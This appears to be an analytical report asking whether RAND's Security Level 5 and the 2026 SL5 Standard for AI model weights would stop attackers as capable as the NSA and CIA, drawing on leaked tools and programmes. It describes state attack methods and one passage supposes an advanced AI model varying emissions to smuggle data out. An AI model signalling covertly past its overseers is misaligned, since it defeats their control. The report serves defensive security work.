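# Whether the highest security levels for AI model weights are designed against Five Eyes-grade attackers

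## Model weights, the Five Eyes leaks and how the two are compared

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of an arrangement of calculations (its architecture) and a very long list of these numbers, which encode the model's abilities. After training, the weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's filters, limits or monitoring.

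Several organisations have published frameworks for protecting AI model weights, and the most ambitious aim to stop the most capable attackers. The US research organisation RAND (2024) defined a top tier of attacker and a matching Security Level 5, and in 2026 the Security Level 5 Task Force published draft controls for reaching that level. The capabilities of the best intelligence services are normally secret, but since 2013 insiders and unknown thieves have leaked documents and tools that reveal much of what the US and British agencies can do. Because both the frameworks and the leaks are public, they can be compared to assess whether the top security levels would stop attackers this capable or were designed against weaker ones.

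### Why a state would want a copy

Stealing weights is attractive mainly because it avoids the cost of training. Training a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, takes a great deal of computing power, data and research, and the weights are the result. RAND's examples, now old, are a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In the same report, RAND estimates that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would pay only to run the model. The thief would also need the architecture, but that is a much smaller secret, more people know it, and an expert might work it out from the weights.

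A government has reasons to steal model weights beyond saving money. RAND worries about misuse in cyberattacks and biotechnology, and a government could use a stolen copy for either without anyone monitoring it. An intelligence service might also want to know what a rival's best system can do.

Model weights are large files, up to terabytes, so moving them out of a building or over a network is easier to notice than moving a password. But customers expect a commercial model to answer at any hour, so its developer cannot lock the weights in a vault and disconnect the power.

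Theft of a model is also permanent. A company can cancel a stolen password or replace a stolen encryption key, but a stolen model keeps working. The owner may not even know about the theft, because copying the model leaves the original in place. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

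### The agencies and five terms

The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence services share much of what they collect. The largest is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks into foreign computers. In the years that the leaks cover, its hacking unit was Tailored Access Operations (TAO). Der Spiegel's *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (2013) reported that the unit infiltrated computers around the world and intercepted deliveries of electronics to plant back doors in them. TRANSCEND Media Service's *NSA ‘Hacking Unit’ Infiltrates Computers around the World* (2013) repeated the NSA's own description of the unit as a "unique national asset". The NSA's British counterpart is the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ).

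The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has its own hacking unit, the Center for Cyber Intelligence. *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, a US Department of Justice press release of February 2024, describes the unit's work as cyber espionage relating to terrorist organisations and foreign governments. Some of the unit's tools were for operations that relied on a person who already had access to the target's network. This matters to AI companies because defences against outside attackers on the internet do little to stop an employee with access.

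Five terms recur in accounts of what these agencies did. Firmware is the code that starts and controls a device's hardware, underneath the operating system. An implant is hidden software or hardware that gives an attacker lasting access to a device. An air gap means that a protected system has no network connection to the outside world. Interdiction means intercepting equipment during shipment, altering it and sending it on to the buyer. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed.

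### Where the public record comes from

Five bodies of material carry most of what the public knows, and they are not equally solid.

Edward Snowden, who worked for the NSA through the contractors Dell and Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists a large archive of internal documents in 2013. Few people know its full size. Cryptome (2013), an online archive that kept a running tally, estimated that the press had released less than 1 per cent of it if the total was at least 250,000 pages, and about 0.04 per cent if the Defense Department's figure of 1.7 million files was right. The Intercept, a news site, added more than 800 pages between May and September 2016. The published documents are manuals, training courses, newsletters and slide presentations. They are good evidence that a programme existed, but somewhat weaker evidence of how well it worked, because people presenting their own projects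 to colleagues tend to dwell on the successes.

The NSA tool catalogue is a separate leak from Snowden's, though readers often confuse the two. Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker (2014), in *Shopping for Spy Gear*, an article that Der Spiegel first ran in December 2013, described an internal catalogue of ways to break into many kinds of electronic device. Its roughly fifty pages date from 2008 and 2009 and list products for TAO's use, at prices from nothing to $250,000. The magazine did not explain how it got them, as WILL's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* noted at the time. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *The US Intelligence Community has a Third Leaker* (2014), thought the catalogue came from a second leaker, who was passing secrets to journalists in Germany. He guessed that this was an NSA employee or contractor there, or a German intelligence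 officer. The journalist James Bamford, who had access to Snowden's whole archive, later searched it and found no reference to the catalogue. The catalogue's content has held up rather well, since code names from it turned up in stolen NSA software three years later. However, an entry shows only that a product was on offer, not that anyone used it or that it worked.

Evidence of actual use comes from the victims' machines. In February 2015 the Moscow security company Kaspersky published *Equation Group*, its research on a hacking group it had named for its fondness for encryption. The report traced the group's operations back to 2001, and perhaps to 1996, and counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries. (The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group*, an entry in its list of cyber operations, gives at least 42 countries.) The researchers suspected that they had found "only a small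 part of the group's activity". They had seen only four major versions of an implant that had reached version 13.

Kaspersky did not name the NSA. *New Smoking Gun Further Ties NSA to Omnipotent “Equation Group” Hackers* (Goodin, 2015) reported that the company would say only that a nation-state with nearly unlimited resources must have sponsored the work. Reuters, however, cited former NSA employees who said that the Equation Group was an NSA project (Fortune, 2017). The Fortune article also reported that Kaspersky had obtained secret source code in 2014, before it announced its discovery, and that the company assumed this was connected with a loss of files at the NSA. Although a Russian company might be biased when writing about American spies, Kaspersky published samples of its technical evidence, which other researchers could check, and nothing in the later leaks counts against the link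 to the NSA.

The strongest confirmation came in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of what it claimed were NSA cyberweapons. The Intercept (2016) compared the files with an NSA manual from Snowden's archive. Operators following the manual had to mark their use of one program with a particular string of characters, and the same string appeared in 14 of the leaked files. A forger could hardly have known the string, because the manual had not been published. The most recent files in that first release were dated 2013, according to Fortune (2016).

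Snowden suggested that the files got out because NSA hackers had left their tools on an outside computer that a rival then took over. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, considered an NSA contractor who had hoarded secrets at home as a possible source of the files, but not as their publisher. Westfield's *Ghost hackers* (2026) still describes the Shadow Brokers' identity as an unsolved mystery.

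The source of the last leak, Vault 7, is known. Joshua Schulte, a software developer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, stole the center's entire archive of tool development in April 2016 and sent it to WikiLeaks, which published material from it 26 times between March and November 2017. A jury convicted him in 2022. The US Department of Justice confirmed during the prosecution that the files were real, and in a press release it called the theft the largest data breach in the CIA's history.

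| Material | Date of contents | Made public | Origin | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden documents | Up to 2013 | From June 2013 | Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Leaked documents, genuine; the press released a small share |
| NSA tool catalogue | 2008–2009 | December 2013 | Unknown, probably not Snowden | Leaked document; later leak matches its code names |
| Equation Group research | 2001 to about 2013 | February 2015 | Kaspersky's study of infected machines | Technical findings; the link to the NSA is an attribution |
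| Shadow Brokers release | First files up to 2013 | From August 2016 | Unknown thief | Leaked software; The Intercept matched it to an NSA manual |
| Vault 7 | Up to 2016 | March–November 2017 | Joshua Schulte, CIA developer | Leaked files; US prosecutors confirmed the theft |

These thefts have some bearing on model weights because the NSA and the CIA were also guarding valuable digital files, and lost them despite having more money and stricter vetting than most companies could manage. RAND cites breaches at US intelligence agencies among its examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and failed anyway. The agencies could not get their files back, and North Korean and Russian hackers later used one of the NSA's stolen tools in their own attacks.

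Governments that say they were attacked have also made accusations, but these deserve less weight. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security announced that it had "solid evidence" of an NSA attack on the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the Foreign Ministry repeated the charge on 27 August 2026. The timing is somewhat suspicious, because US law enforcement had just seized internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using, and CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) reported Beijing's statement as a reply to that. The accusation may well be true, since an attack on a foreign time service would fit the NSA's conduct in the Snowden documents. But China is a party to the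 dispute, and no leaked document or independent research supports its claim. Accusations by Russian state bodies call for the same caution. None of the verdicts on particular defences relies on such claims.

### A minimum, and an old one

Most of the leaked documents date from about 2007 to 2016. Even *XKEYSCORE* (Marquis-Boire, Greenwald and Lee, 2015), one of the largest single releases from Snowden's archive, includes no documents from after 2013. So the newest detailed evidence is more than a decade old for the NSA and about ten years old for the CIA.

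Such material shows the minimum an agency could do. If a document from 2010 and an infected computer both show that an agency had a capability, it could do at least that in 2010, and probably more, given how little of the archive is public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an estimate based only on detected operations would be too low, and cites cases in which states developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

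The leaks don't show what the agencies can do in 2026. Manufacturers have fixed many of the flaws that the old tools depended on, a tool for a 2009 firewall is obsolete, and encryption is far more common, so some methods of attack have surely stopped working. But RAND notes that state agencies maintain and reuse their capabilities, so each new attack takes far fewer resources than the first. Services with budgets in the billions are also unlikely to have stopped improving. The safest reading is that the agencies still have the same kinds of capability, even though the individual tools have expired. An agency that could once hide in firmware or cross an air gap has presumably kept trying against newer equipment, with an unknown rate of success.

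A defence therefore needs to stop at least the capabilities of 2013, but doing so doesn't show that it would stop the more advanced ones attackers are likely to have now.

### Three questions and three verdicts

The comparison puts the same questions to each leaked capability and the framework that ought to deal with it:

1. Do the framework's authors name the capability, or at least describe it clearly enough that a security team would know to look for it?
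2. Do they set a specific measure against it? "Use strong supply chain security" does not count, but a requirement to check each delivered server against a known-good record does.
3. Would the measure still work if the attacker could influence the people, products or standards that it relies on?

The question about influence accounts for most of the difficulty. Every defence relies on trusted people or things, such as a chipmaker, an encryption standard or an employee with the right to approve a change. Ordinary criminals mostly can't influence these, but a major intelligence service may be able to. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion, placing job candidates and putting deliberate back doors in products and algorithms.

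A rule that servers accept only firmware carrying the manufacturer's digital signature is a specific measure against tampered firmware. The rule is worth having because it stops attackers who alter the code but lack the manufacturer's signing key. However, an attacker who has stolen the key, or has the manufacturer's help, can sign the altered code, and the server will accept it.

That example would get the middle of three verdicts, "holds under a stated condition", which means the measure works as long as a specific condition outside it remains true. That condition must be included in the verdict. "Plausibly holds" is for a measure that passes on all three questions, so that the attacker would need something beyond the documented capability and beyond influence over a single supplier, employee or standard. The word "plausibly" is needed because no public test has tried these frameworks against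 an agency of this class, and a well-designed control can still fail if it is installed carelessly.

"Assumes a weaker adversary" applies where a paper leaves the capability out, addresses it only in general terms, or relies on a measure that an attacker with the documented reach could get around. It also applies where the assumed adversary lacks legal power rather than skill. A control that works well against a foreign service that has to stay hidden may do little against a government that can send the developer a court order. RAND acknowledges that most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign nation working in secret.

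## RAND's top attacker tier and its Security Level 5

The terms OC5 and SL5 come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. OC stands for operational capacity, meaning the people, money and access behind a single attack, and SL stands for security level. Each scale has five levels, matched by number, so a system at SL1 should stop amateurs (OC1), and a system at SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable intelligence services (OC5).

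Later work still uses RAND's scales. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its central term, SL5, from RAND. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five attacker tiers to the know-how behind AI training, which is harder to secure than a file. Any weakness in RAND's definition of OC5 therefore carries over into newer work.

### How RAND built the two scales

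RAND's main evidence is interviews with 32 people: six government national security staff who specialise in information security, six security experts from industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The report's conclusion gives the number as 31, but the breakdown adds up to 32. In the acknowledgments, RAND thanks Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger, both former senior NSA officials, so it had some access to people who had worked at a Five Eyes agency. Not everyone RAND consulted supports all of the report's conclusions.

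RAND then compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. These range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or seizing the building with soldiers. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public.

The experts then scored the feasibility of each vector for each attacker tier by estimating the chance that a single operation would succeed. A score of 1 means up to 20 per cent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. The experts commented on drafts and debated the scores in workshops. Most gave views on only a minority of the vectors, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass"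 of opinion rather than true averages.

RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong at which level. A defence against an attack vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Side-channel attacks, for example, infer secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions, sound or power use. They score 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. SL4 is therefore the first level to include protection against them, but only against the simplest kinds. SL5 adds stronger measures. RAND adjusted the resulting lists through further rounds of consultation.

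### What separates OC5 from OC4

| | OC4: standard operations | OC5: top-priority operations |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 100, experienced in several relevant professions | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art |
| Time | One year | Several years |
| Budget for the operation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion |
| Existing resources | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | The same state resources, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades |
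| Frequency | The top nations can run more than 100 a year | A handful |

RAND's attacker tiers classify operations, not organisations. Most NSA operations would be at OC4, and the few that the US government cares about most would be at OC5. "Five Eyes-grade" therefore does not correspond to a single tier, and the security a developer needs depends partly on how much an attacker wants its model.

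The figures are also upper limits, because RAND defines each tier as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a team of the stated size. A state that spent $3 billion on stealing a model would exceed the top tier, and RAND defines no security level above SL5.

With ten times the people and a hundred times the money, one might expect OC5 to be better at everything. The experts did not think so. Of the 38 vectors, 14 have the same score in both tiers. OC4 already scores 5 for finding and using individual zero-days, for tampering with the services and equipment a company uses, and for compromising the code a company builds into its own software. Only six vectors rise by two points:

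- reaching an air-gapped network (from 2 to 4)
- armed break-in (from 2 to 4)
- evading physical access controls (from 3 to 5)
- placing a job candidate inside the company (from 3 to 5)
- putting pressure on the organisation as a whole (from 3 to 5)
- gaining access that the organisation itself approves (from 3 to 5)

Apart from the air gap, these involve personnel and physical security. By RAND's numbers, a company moving from SL4 to SL5 mostly needs to worry about traditional espionage.

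### The Five Eyes evidence behind the scores

RAND collected hundreds of real attacks to show that the attack vectors it describes were feasible. Criminals, academic researchers, and the Chinese, Russian and North Korean states carried out many of them. But some of the most advanced came from the United States and its partners, and the public knows about several of these only through leaks.

| Attack vector | US cases that RAND cites | OC4 score | OC5 score |
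|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using individual zero-days | EternalBlue, an NSA exploit; the CIA's collection in Vault 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromised services and equipment | Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned | 5 | 5 |
| Direct physical access | Stuxnet, the US-Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme | 3 | 4 |
| Deliberate back doors in security products and standards | Crypto AG again; Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in which the NSA allegedly placed a back door | 2 | 2 |

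These cases affected the scores through one rule. When an expert called an attack infeasible for some tier and documented cases showed otherwise, RAND disregarded the expert. The leaks therefore set a minimum for the estimates, but they could not raise a score very far, because a known case proves that an attack is possible without showing how often it would succeed.

RAND scores deliberate back doors at 2 for both tiers, meaning a 20 to 40 per cent chance. For OC5, only a military takeover scores as low. This seems low given RAND's examples, which are mostly American and include an operation that gave the CIA other countries' secrets for decades. RAND explains that back doors in popular infrastructure are extremely difficult for anyone without great influence over standards or technology. They are "challenging but possible" for the few who have that influence, though the NSA's own record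 was mixed.

The score of 2 may not fit the NSA, because RAND gives two descriptions of the attacker the experts were scoring. A note under the scores refers to an arbitrary actor from the tier, but the instructions for interpreting them refer to the most capable one. If the note is right, the score averages the NSA with services that have no comparable power over American companies and standards bodies, and it probably understates what a Five Eyes agency could do.

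### How OC5 compares with the NSA's GENIE programme

RAND also uses leaked figures to show the scale of state hacking. In August 2013 the Washington Post reported on a secret US intelligence budget that Snowden had provided. US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, according to The Japan Times' reprint of the story, *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013). They also broke into foreign networks and placed implants in computers and network equipment under a $652 million project code-named GENIE.

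Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries* quotes more figures from the Post's reporting. GENIE had a staff of 1,870 and, in 2011, 68,975 machines with active implants. It made full use of only 8,448 of those machines, or about 12 per cent.

Drawing on the same reporting, RAND writes that US agencies had "plans to place millions" of implants, which goes slightly beyond the passage Techdirt quotes. That passage gives the capacity of an automated control system, TURBINE, which could manage "potentially millions" of implants, but no target for how many machines to infect.

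An OC5 operation is very large compared with GENIE. It would occupy about 1,000 people, more than half of GENIE's staff, so the programme that managed nearly 70,000 infected machines could have staffed one such operation but not two. GENIE's $652 million comes from a budget document, so it presumably covers a single year. An OC5 operation that spread $1 billion over three years would cost about $333 million a year, roughly half of GENIE's budget.

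OC4 also looks large. If each of the 231 operations had used OC4's full 100 people for a year, they would have needed 23,100 people, more than twelve times GENIE's staff. Other programmes surely contributed, and the 231 operations may not be GENIE's work at all, but most of them must have used far fewer than 100 people. RAND's claim that a top nation can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year is believable if it means operations of up to that size, but much less believable if it means operations at full size.

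### Whether the leaked methods were routine

If US agencies infected tens of thousands of machines, much of the activity the leaks describe was routine. That activity would fall under OC4, so SL4 should be enough to withstand it.

Considerable evidence supports this inference. The NSA's catalogue of priced tools suggests that operators could draw on an existing stock, and the Equation Group had too many victims for each to have been a top priority. GENIE's budget averages about $9,500 per implanted machine. RAND's scores are also consistent with the inference, since OC4 already gets the maximum for zero-days and for compromised equipment.

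Some of the leaked projects were clearly not routine. Owning a cipher company for decades is more than 100 people could do in a year, and so is influencing an encryption standard. But once such a project succeeds, an agency can use the results in ordinary operations against much less important targets at little extra cost, provided it accepts the risk of discovery. The OC4 budget limit therefore does little to restrict which tools an OC4 operation can use.

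OC4 covers many of the world's intelligence services as well as the best ones, and a standard NSA operation would be near the top of the tier. A defence that stops most OC4 operations could therefore still fail against those that start with the NSA's stock of tools.

GENIE had far more access than its staff could exploit, as the 12 per cent figure shows, so the scarce resource seems to have been people. This suggests that when an agency moves a target to the top of its list, it mainly adds analysts, engineers and field officers who work on that target for years, probably with many of the same tools. The evidence is thin because it comes from one programme in one year, but it fits RAND's scores, which rise most between the two tiers for human and physical operations.

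The inference mostly holds for the tools, but it doesn't show that SL4 would stop them. Routine success against ordinary networks is little evidence of success against SL4's defences, and nobody has published a test of that. SL4 also depends on technology that was immature in 2024. It requires confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND wanted that area to resist physical attack, but the versions then available for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, did not. RAND also wanted an audit of the source code behind all hardware, and described network cards and graphics processors as a particularly large gap.

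### What SL5 requires

SL5 includes everything in the four lower levels. Its own additions start with isolation, and RAND offers two ways of achieving it.

The first is a completely isolated network. People can work with the weights inside it, but several of them must approve any data that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month, a small fraction of a large model's size. RAND expects training and some research to take place there.

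The second is for models that serve customers and so cannot be cut off. RAND proposes a sealed device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that banks and internet authorities use to store their most valuable encryption keys and use them without ever releasing them. The proposed device could run the model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), but it would have no function for releasing the weights. The hardware would have to enforce this, because an attacker might get around a rule that exists only in software. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

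SL5 requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component behaves as specified, for the hardware components on which the weights' security depends. Connections to the outside must add noise and delays to hinder side-channel attacks, and computation time must not depend on the values of the weights. Technicians must physically remove or disable cameras, speakers, radio antennas and USB ports in the isolated network, because an intruder could reverse a software setting.

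RAND asks that the sealed device's enclosure conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, has no such level. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) describes the standard as providing "four increasing, qualitative levels of security". Perhaps RAND meant Level 4, the highest. The mistake does not undermine the idea of a sealed device, but it leaves the enclosure without a usable test. Such a test would help, because the experts gave OC5 a 40 to 60 per cent chance of penetrating physical hardware security. RAND does warn that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends asking the national security agencies for guidance.

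SL5 requires the building to have several armed guards at all times and protection equal to what the US government demands for its most sensitive intelligence. Nobody may use the system alone, even with full authorisation. Staff must frequently inspect every device in the isolated network, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. If someone loses a key to the weights, the data cannot be recovered, because a recovery procedure would give attackers another way in.

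RAND's supplier rules require a developer to write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. For hardware that the developer does not make itself, RAND suggests that the same community provide a short list of trusted manufacturers. This is a sensible defence against a foreign intelligence service, but it requires the developer to trust its own government's agencies, which most of RAND's analysis does not treat as attackers.

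SL5 adds surprisingly little on personnel. Its one new measure is protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material, including bodyguards and counterintelligence support, to make threats and extortion harder. The other measures come from lower levels. SL3 introduces background checks, with further screening every six months for people with access to the weights, and SL4 adds a reliability programme like the one for Americans who work with nuclear weapons. Yet OC5 scores 5 on all five human intelligence vectors, which include several of the largest increases over OC4. RAND seems to rely on isolation and supervision to limit what a recruited insider could do. That is reasonable against an insider who wants to carry the weights out, but less reassuring against one who helps to design or approve the defences.

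SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, up from two at SL3 and four at SL4. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system is considered to have failed. RAND wants this many layers because OC5 attackers often find zero-days and unexpected methods. It does not list what the eight layers should be.

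### A weaker promise than the other levels

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" attackers of the matching tier, and SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". The first four definitions predict an outcome, but the fifth requires only that the claim be plausible, so a system could meet the SL5 definition even if the claim turned out to be false.

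SL5 also requires a system to stop only "most" OC5 operations. RAND uses the same word at SL2 and SL4, and puts no percentage on it. If a defence had an 80 per cent chance of stopping any one OC5 operation, and four states each made one independent attempt, the chance of stopping all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The developer would be more likely than not to suffer a theft, which cannot be undone, even with a system that stops most attacks.

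The definition in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is slightly stronger than RAND's. It describes a security posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, and omits RAND's qualifiers "be claimed to" and "most".

### Scores that do not test SL5

An expert's score for OC5, whether a 5 or a 2, does not show how well SL5 would work. The experts scored attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defences, which include antivirus software, a firewall and basic staff training. If an attack targeted a specific defence, such as secure hardware, they assumed that the victim had that defence. They also counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if it did not obtain them.

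The scores are therefore useful for deciding which attacks a defender should prepare for. They contain no estimate of how OC5 would fare against a finished SL5 system, and RAND gives none elsewhere. The expectation that SL5's measures would stop OC5 rests on the judgement of the people who drew up the list.

By RAND's own method, the SL5 benchmark also has at least one gap. A military takeover scores above 1 only for OC5, so SL5 should include a defence against it. The closest measure in the benchmark is armed guards, who would not hold off an army. RAND may well have thought this a matter for governments, but it didn't exclude the attack vector.

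### A level that nobody could reach in 2024

"Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", RAND wrote in 2024, and meeting it in full would probably require help from the national security community. RAND did not believe standard products and methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It had tried to leave out measures that needed new research or might prove infeasible. The sealed device for weights is a borderline case, because RAND left open how developers could copy weights between devices, how the devices would work together during training, and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers.

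RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models. It uses strict separation between parts of the system, links that physically carry data in only one direction, and formally verified communication between the parts. Its drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software. The design weakens the 2024 verdict for running a finished model, though it has not yet been tested against a real attacker. It helps much less with training and research, where staff need to change software constantly.

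### The experts' disagreement

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. At the extremes, some thought that SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

The published evidence counts against the first view. SL3 has two independent layers, and some of its main protections are software controls. An agency with a large stock of zero-days could plausibly defeat both layers. The Vault 7 leak showed that the CIA had working attacks on phones, computers, routers and browsers at the same time. RAND therefore moves the critical protections into hardware at SL4 instead of relying on software alone.

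The leaks count against the opposite view, because they show that the agencies have limits. The NSA had a mixed record with back doors, for example, and its staff could not fully exploit many of the GENIE implants. A defence that forces an attacker to recruit several insiders, or to spend years on one target, makes an attack harder even if it eventually succeeds. The opposite view is still harder to refute, because its supporters can always point to capabilities that remain secret, but they could use that argument against any defence.

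The interviewees also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Limits on how much data may leave a system caused a "heated debate": some experts thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to ordinary work. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm productivity and company culture. Interviewees overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, and also sound basic security infrastructure.

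RAND reports that views on feasibility differed more for OC4 and OC5 than for the weaker tiers, and most on attacks that academics rarely study or that few attackers can carry out. Zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks were particularly contentious. Intelligence officials are likely to know more about these subjects than company security staff, but these are also the subjects on which they are least free to explain their views. RAND combined the answers into single scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether respondents with government experience were more pessimistic than the others.

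## The SL5 Standard of 2026

RAND describes SL5 as a list of measures, without the detail a security team would need to build a data centre. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (version 0.1) dated March 2026, is intended to add that detail, including which construction rules to follow, what to demand from a chipmaker and how many years ahead to ask.

### Who wrote it and what it is for

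The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project founded in March 2025 and led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. Reiner also runs the Institute for Security and Technology, the US non-profit that houses the task force. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) described a group of around 40 people working "quietly". By the time of the draft, the technical side alone had about 100 people from frontier AI companies, government and data centre operators.

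Thiergart and Reiner wrote the Standard with four colleagues. The contributors they thank include Anthropic's deputy head of information security, OpenAI's head of information security and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director who had earlier run the agency's hacking unit, TAO. Joyce therefore knew Five Eyes hacking first-hand, but the Standard does not say which parts he influenced. It also warns that the contributors do not necessarily endorse its contents.

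The Task Force wants companies to have the option of working at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, rather than to work at it now. A company should then be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. (The Task Force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months.) Six months is enough time to change a company's rules but not to build a shielded data centre or obtain a new kind of chip, so version 0.1 covers only what a company must plan years ahead.

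The SL5 Standard contains 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. They form an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which means they add to that catalogue and set specific values. The plan is to take most of the remaining controls from Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. An online *SL5 Control Catalog* also starts from Impact Level 6, changes some of its selections and adds other controls.

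The draft standard is intended mainly for companies whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. At that stage, according to the draft, a model earns more by speeding up its owner's research than by answering customers. The architecture therefore supports training and internal use, and it has no publicly accessible parts. This avoids the problem that led RAND to propose a sealed device for models that serve customers, but the draft offers no solution for a company that wants to sell access to the same model.

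### The same attacker, but more to protect

The SL5 Standard describes its attacker almost word for word as RAND describes OC5, with the same headcount and budget. It replaces RAND's 38 scored attack vectors with six broad categories: insiders, supply chains, physical intrusion, network attacks, side channels and hostile inputs to AI systems. Its 30 references do not include the Snowden documents, the Shadow Brokers' files or Vault 7. These leaks may well have been considered during drafting, but a reader cannot tell which known capability a given control is meant to stop.

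The SL5 Standard lists more things to protect than RAND does. It includes "covered models", which are models above a capability threshold that each company sets for itself, as well as research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could use to imitate the model. Besides secrecy, the standard aims for integrity (nobody has tampered with the models or research) and availability (they keep working).

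Thiergart explained why in her talk. A research secret can be a couple of lines of code, which makes it much harder to guard than a huge file of weights. Sabotage becomes more tempting as AI takes over AI research, because a developer that loses days or weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up. Sabotage would tempt even an attacker that already had an equally good model and no reason to steal one.

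The draft's strongest control, a limit on outgoing data, does not protect everything on the wider list. It can hold back terabytes of weights but not a few lines of code. RAND similarly noted in its 2026 work that algorithmic insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

### Buildings and the network

The outermost protection is the building. The Standard takes its construction rules from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Every computer that can reach protected information must stand in a "Red Zone", a soundproofed enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised colleague. They may not bring in cameras, microphones or wireless devices.

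Red Zones also need TEMPEST protection, which stops information from leaking through electromagnetic and other emissions. Shielding keeps radio signals inside, and dedicated power equipment stops eavesdroppers from learning anything from the electricity supply. Racks in the most sensitive area need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or ten billion times in power, across most radio frequencies. Unusually, the SL5 Standard also justifies this on the grounds that an advanced AI model might itself vary a machine's emissions to send messages out.

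The SL5 Network is inside the Red Zones and has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and data centres elsewhere. At each end of a link between sites, traffic passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. The term "air-gapped" is slightly generous for this arrangement, because over long distances the separation from the outside world depends on encryption rather than a physical gap.

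### Weight enclaves and the output cap

The weights stay in smaller areas within that network called weight enclaves. Training, fine-tuning and running the model happen there, along with research that examines the weights directly. The Standard forbids staff to write and run code interactively inside an enclave. All code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. Experiments that AI models design and run take place elsewhere on the SL5 Network, on confined machines with few privileges, because researchers could hardly work if a person had to review every script.

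Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave in a given time. This cap is a sensible defense against a very capable attacker because it doesn't depend on noticing the theft. Even an intruder who has defeated every monitoring system can send a very large file out only at the capped rate.

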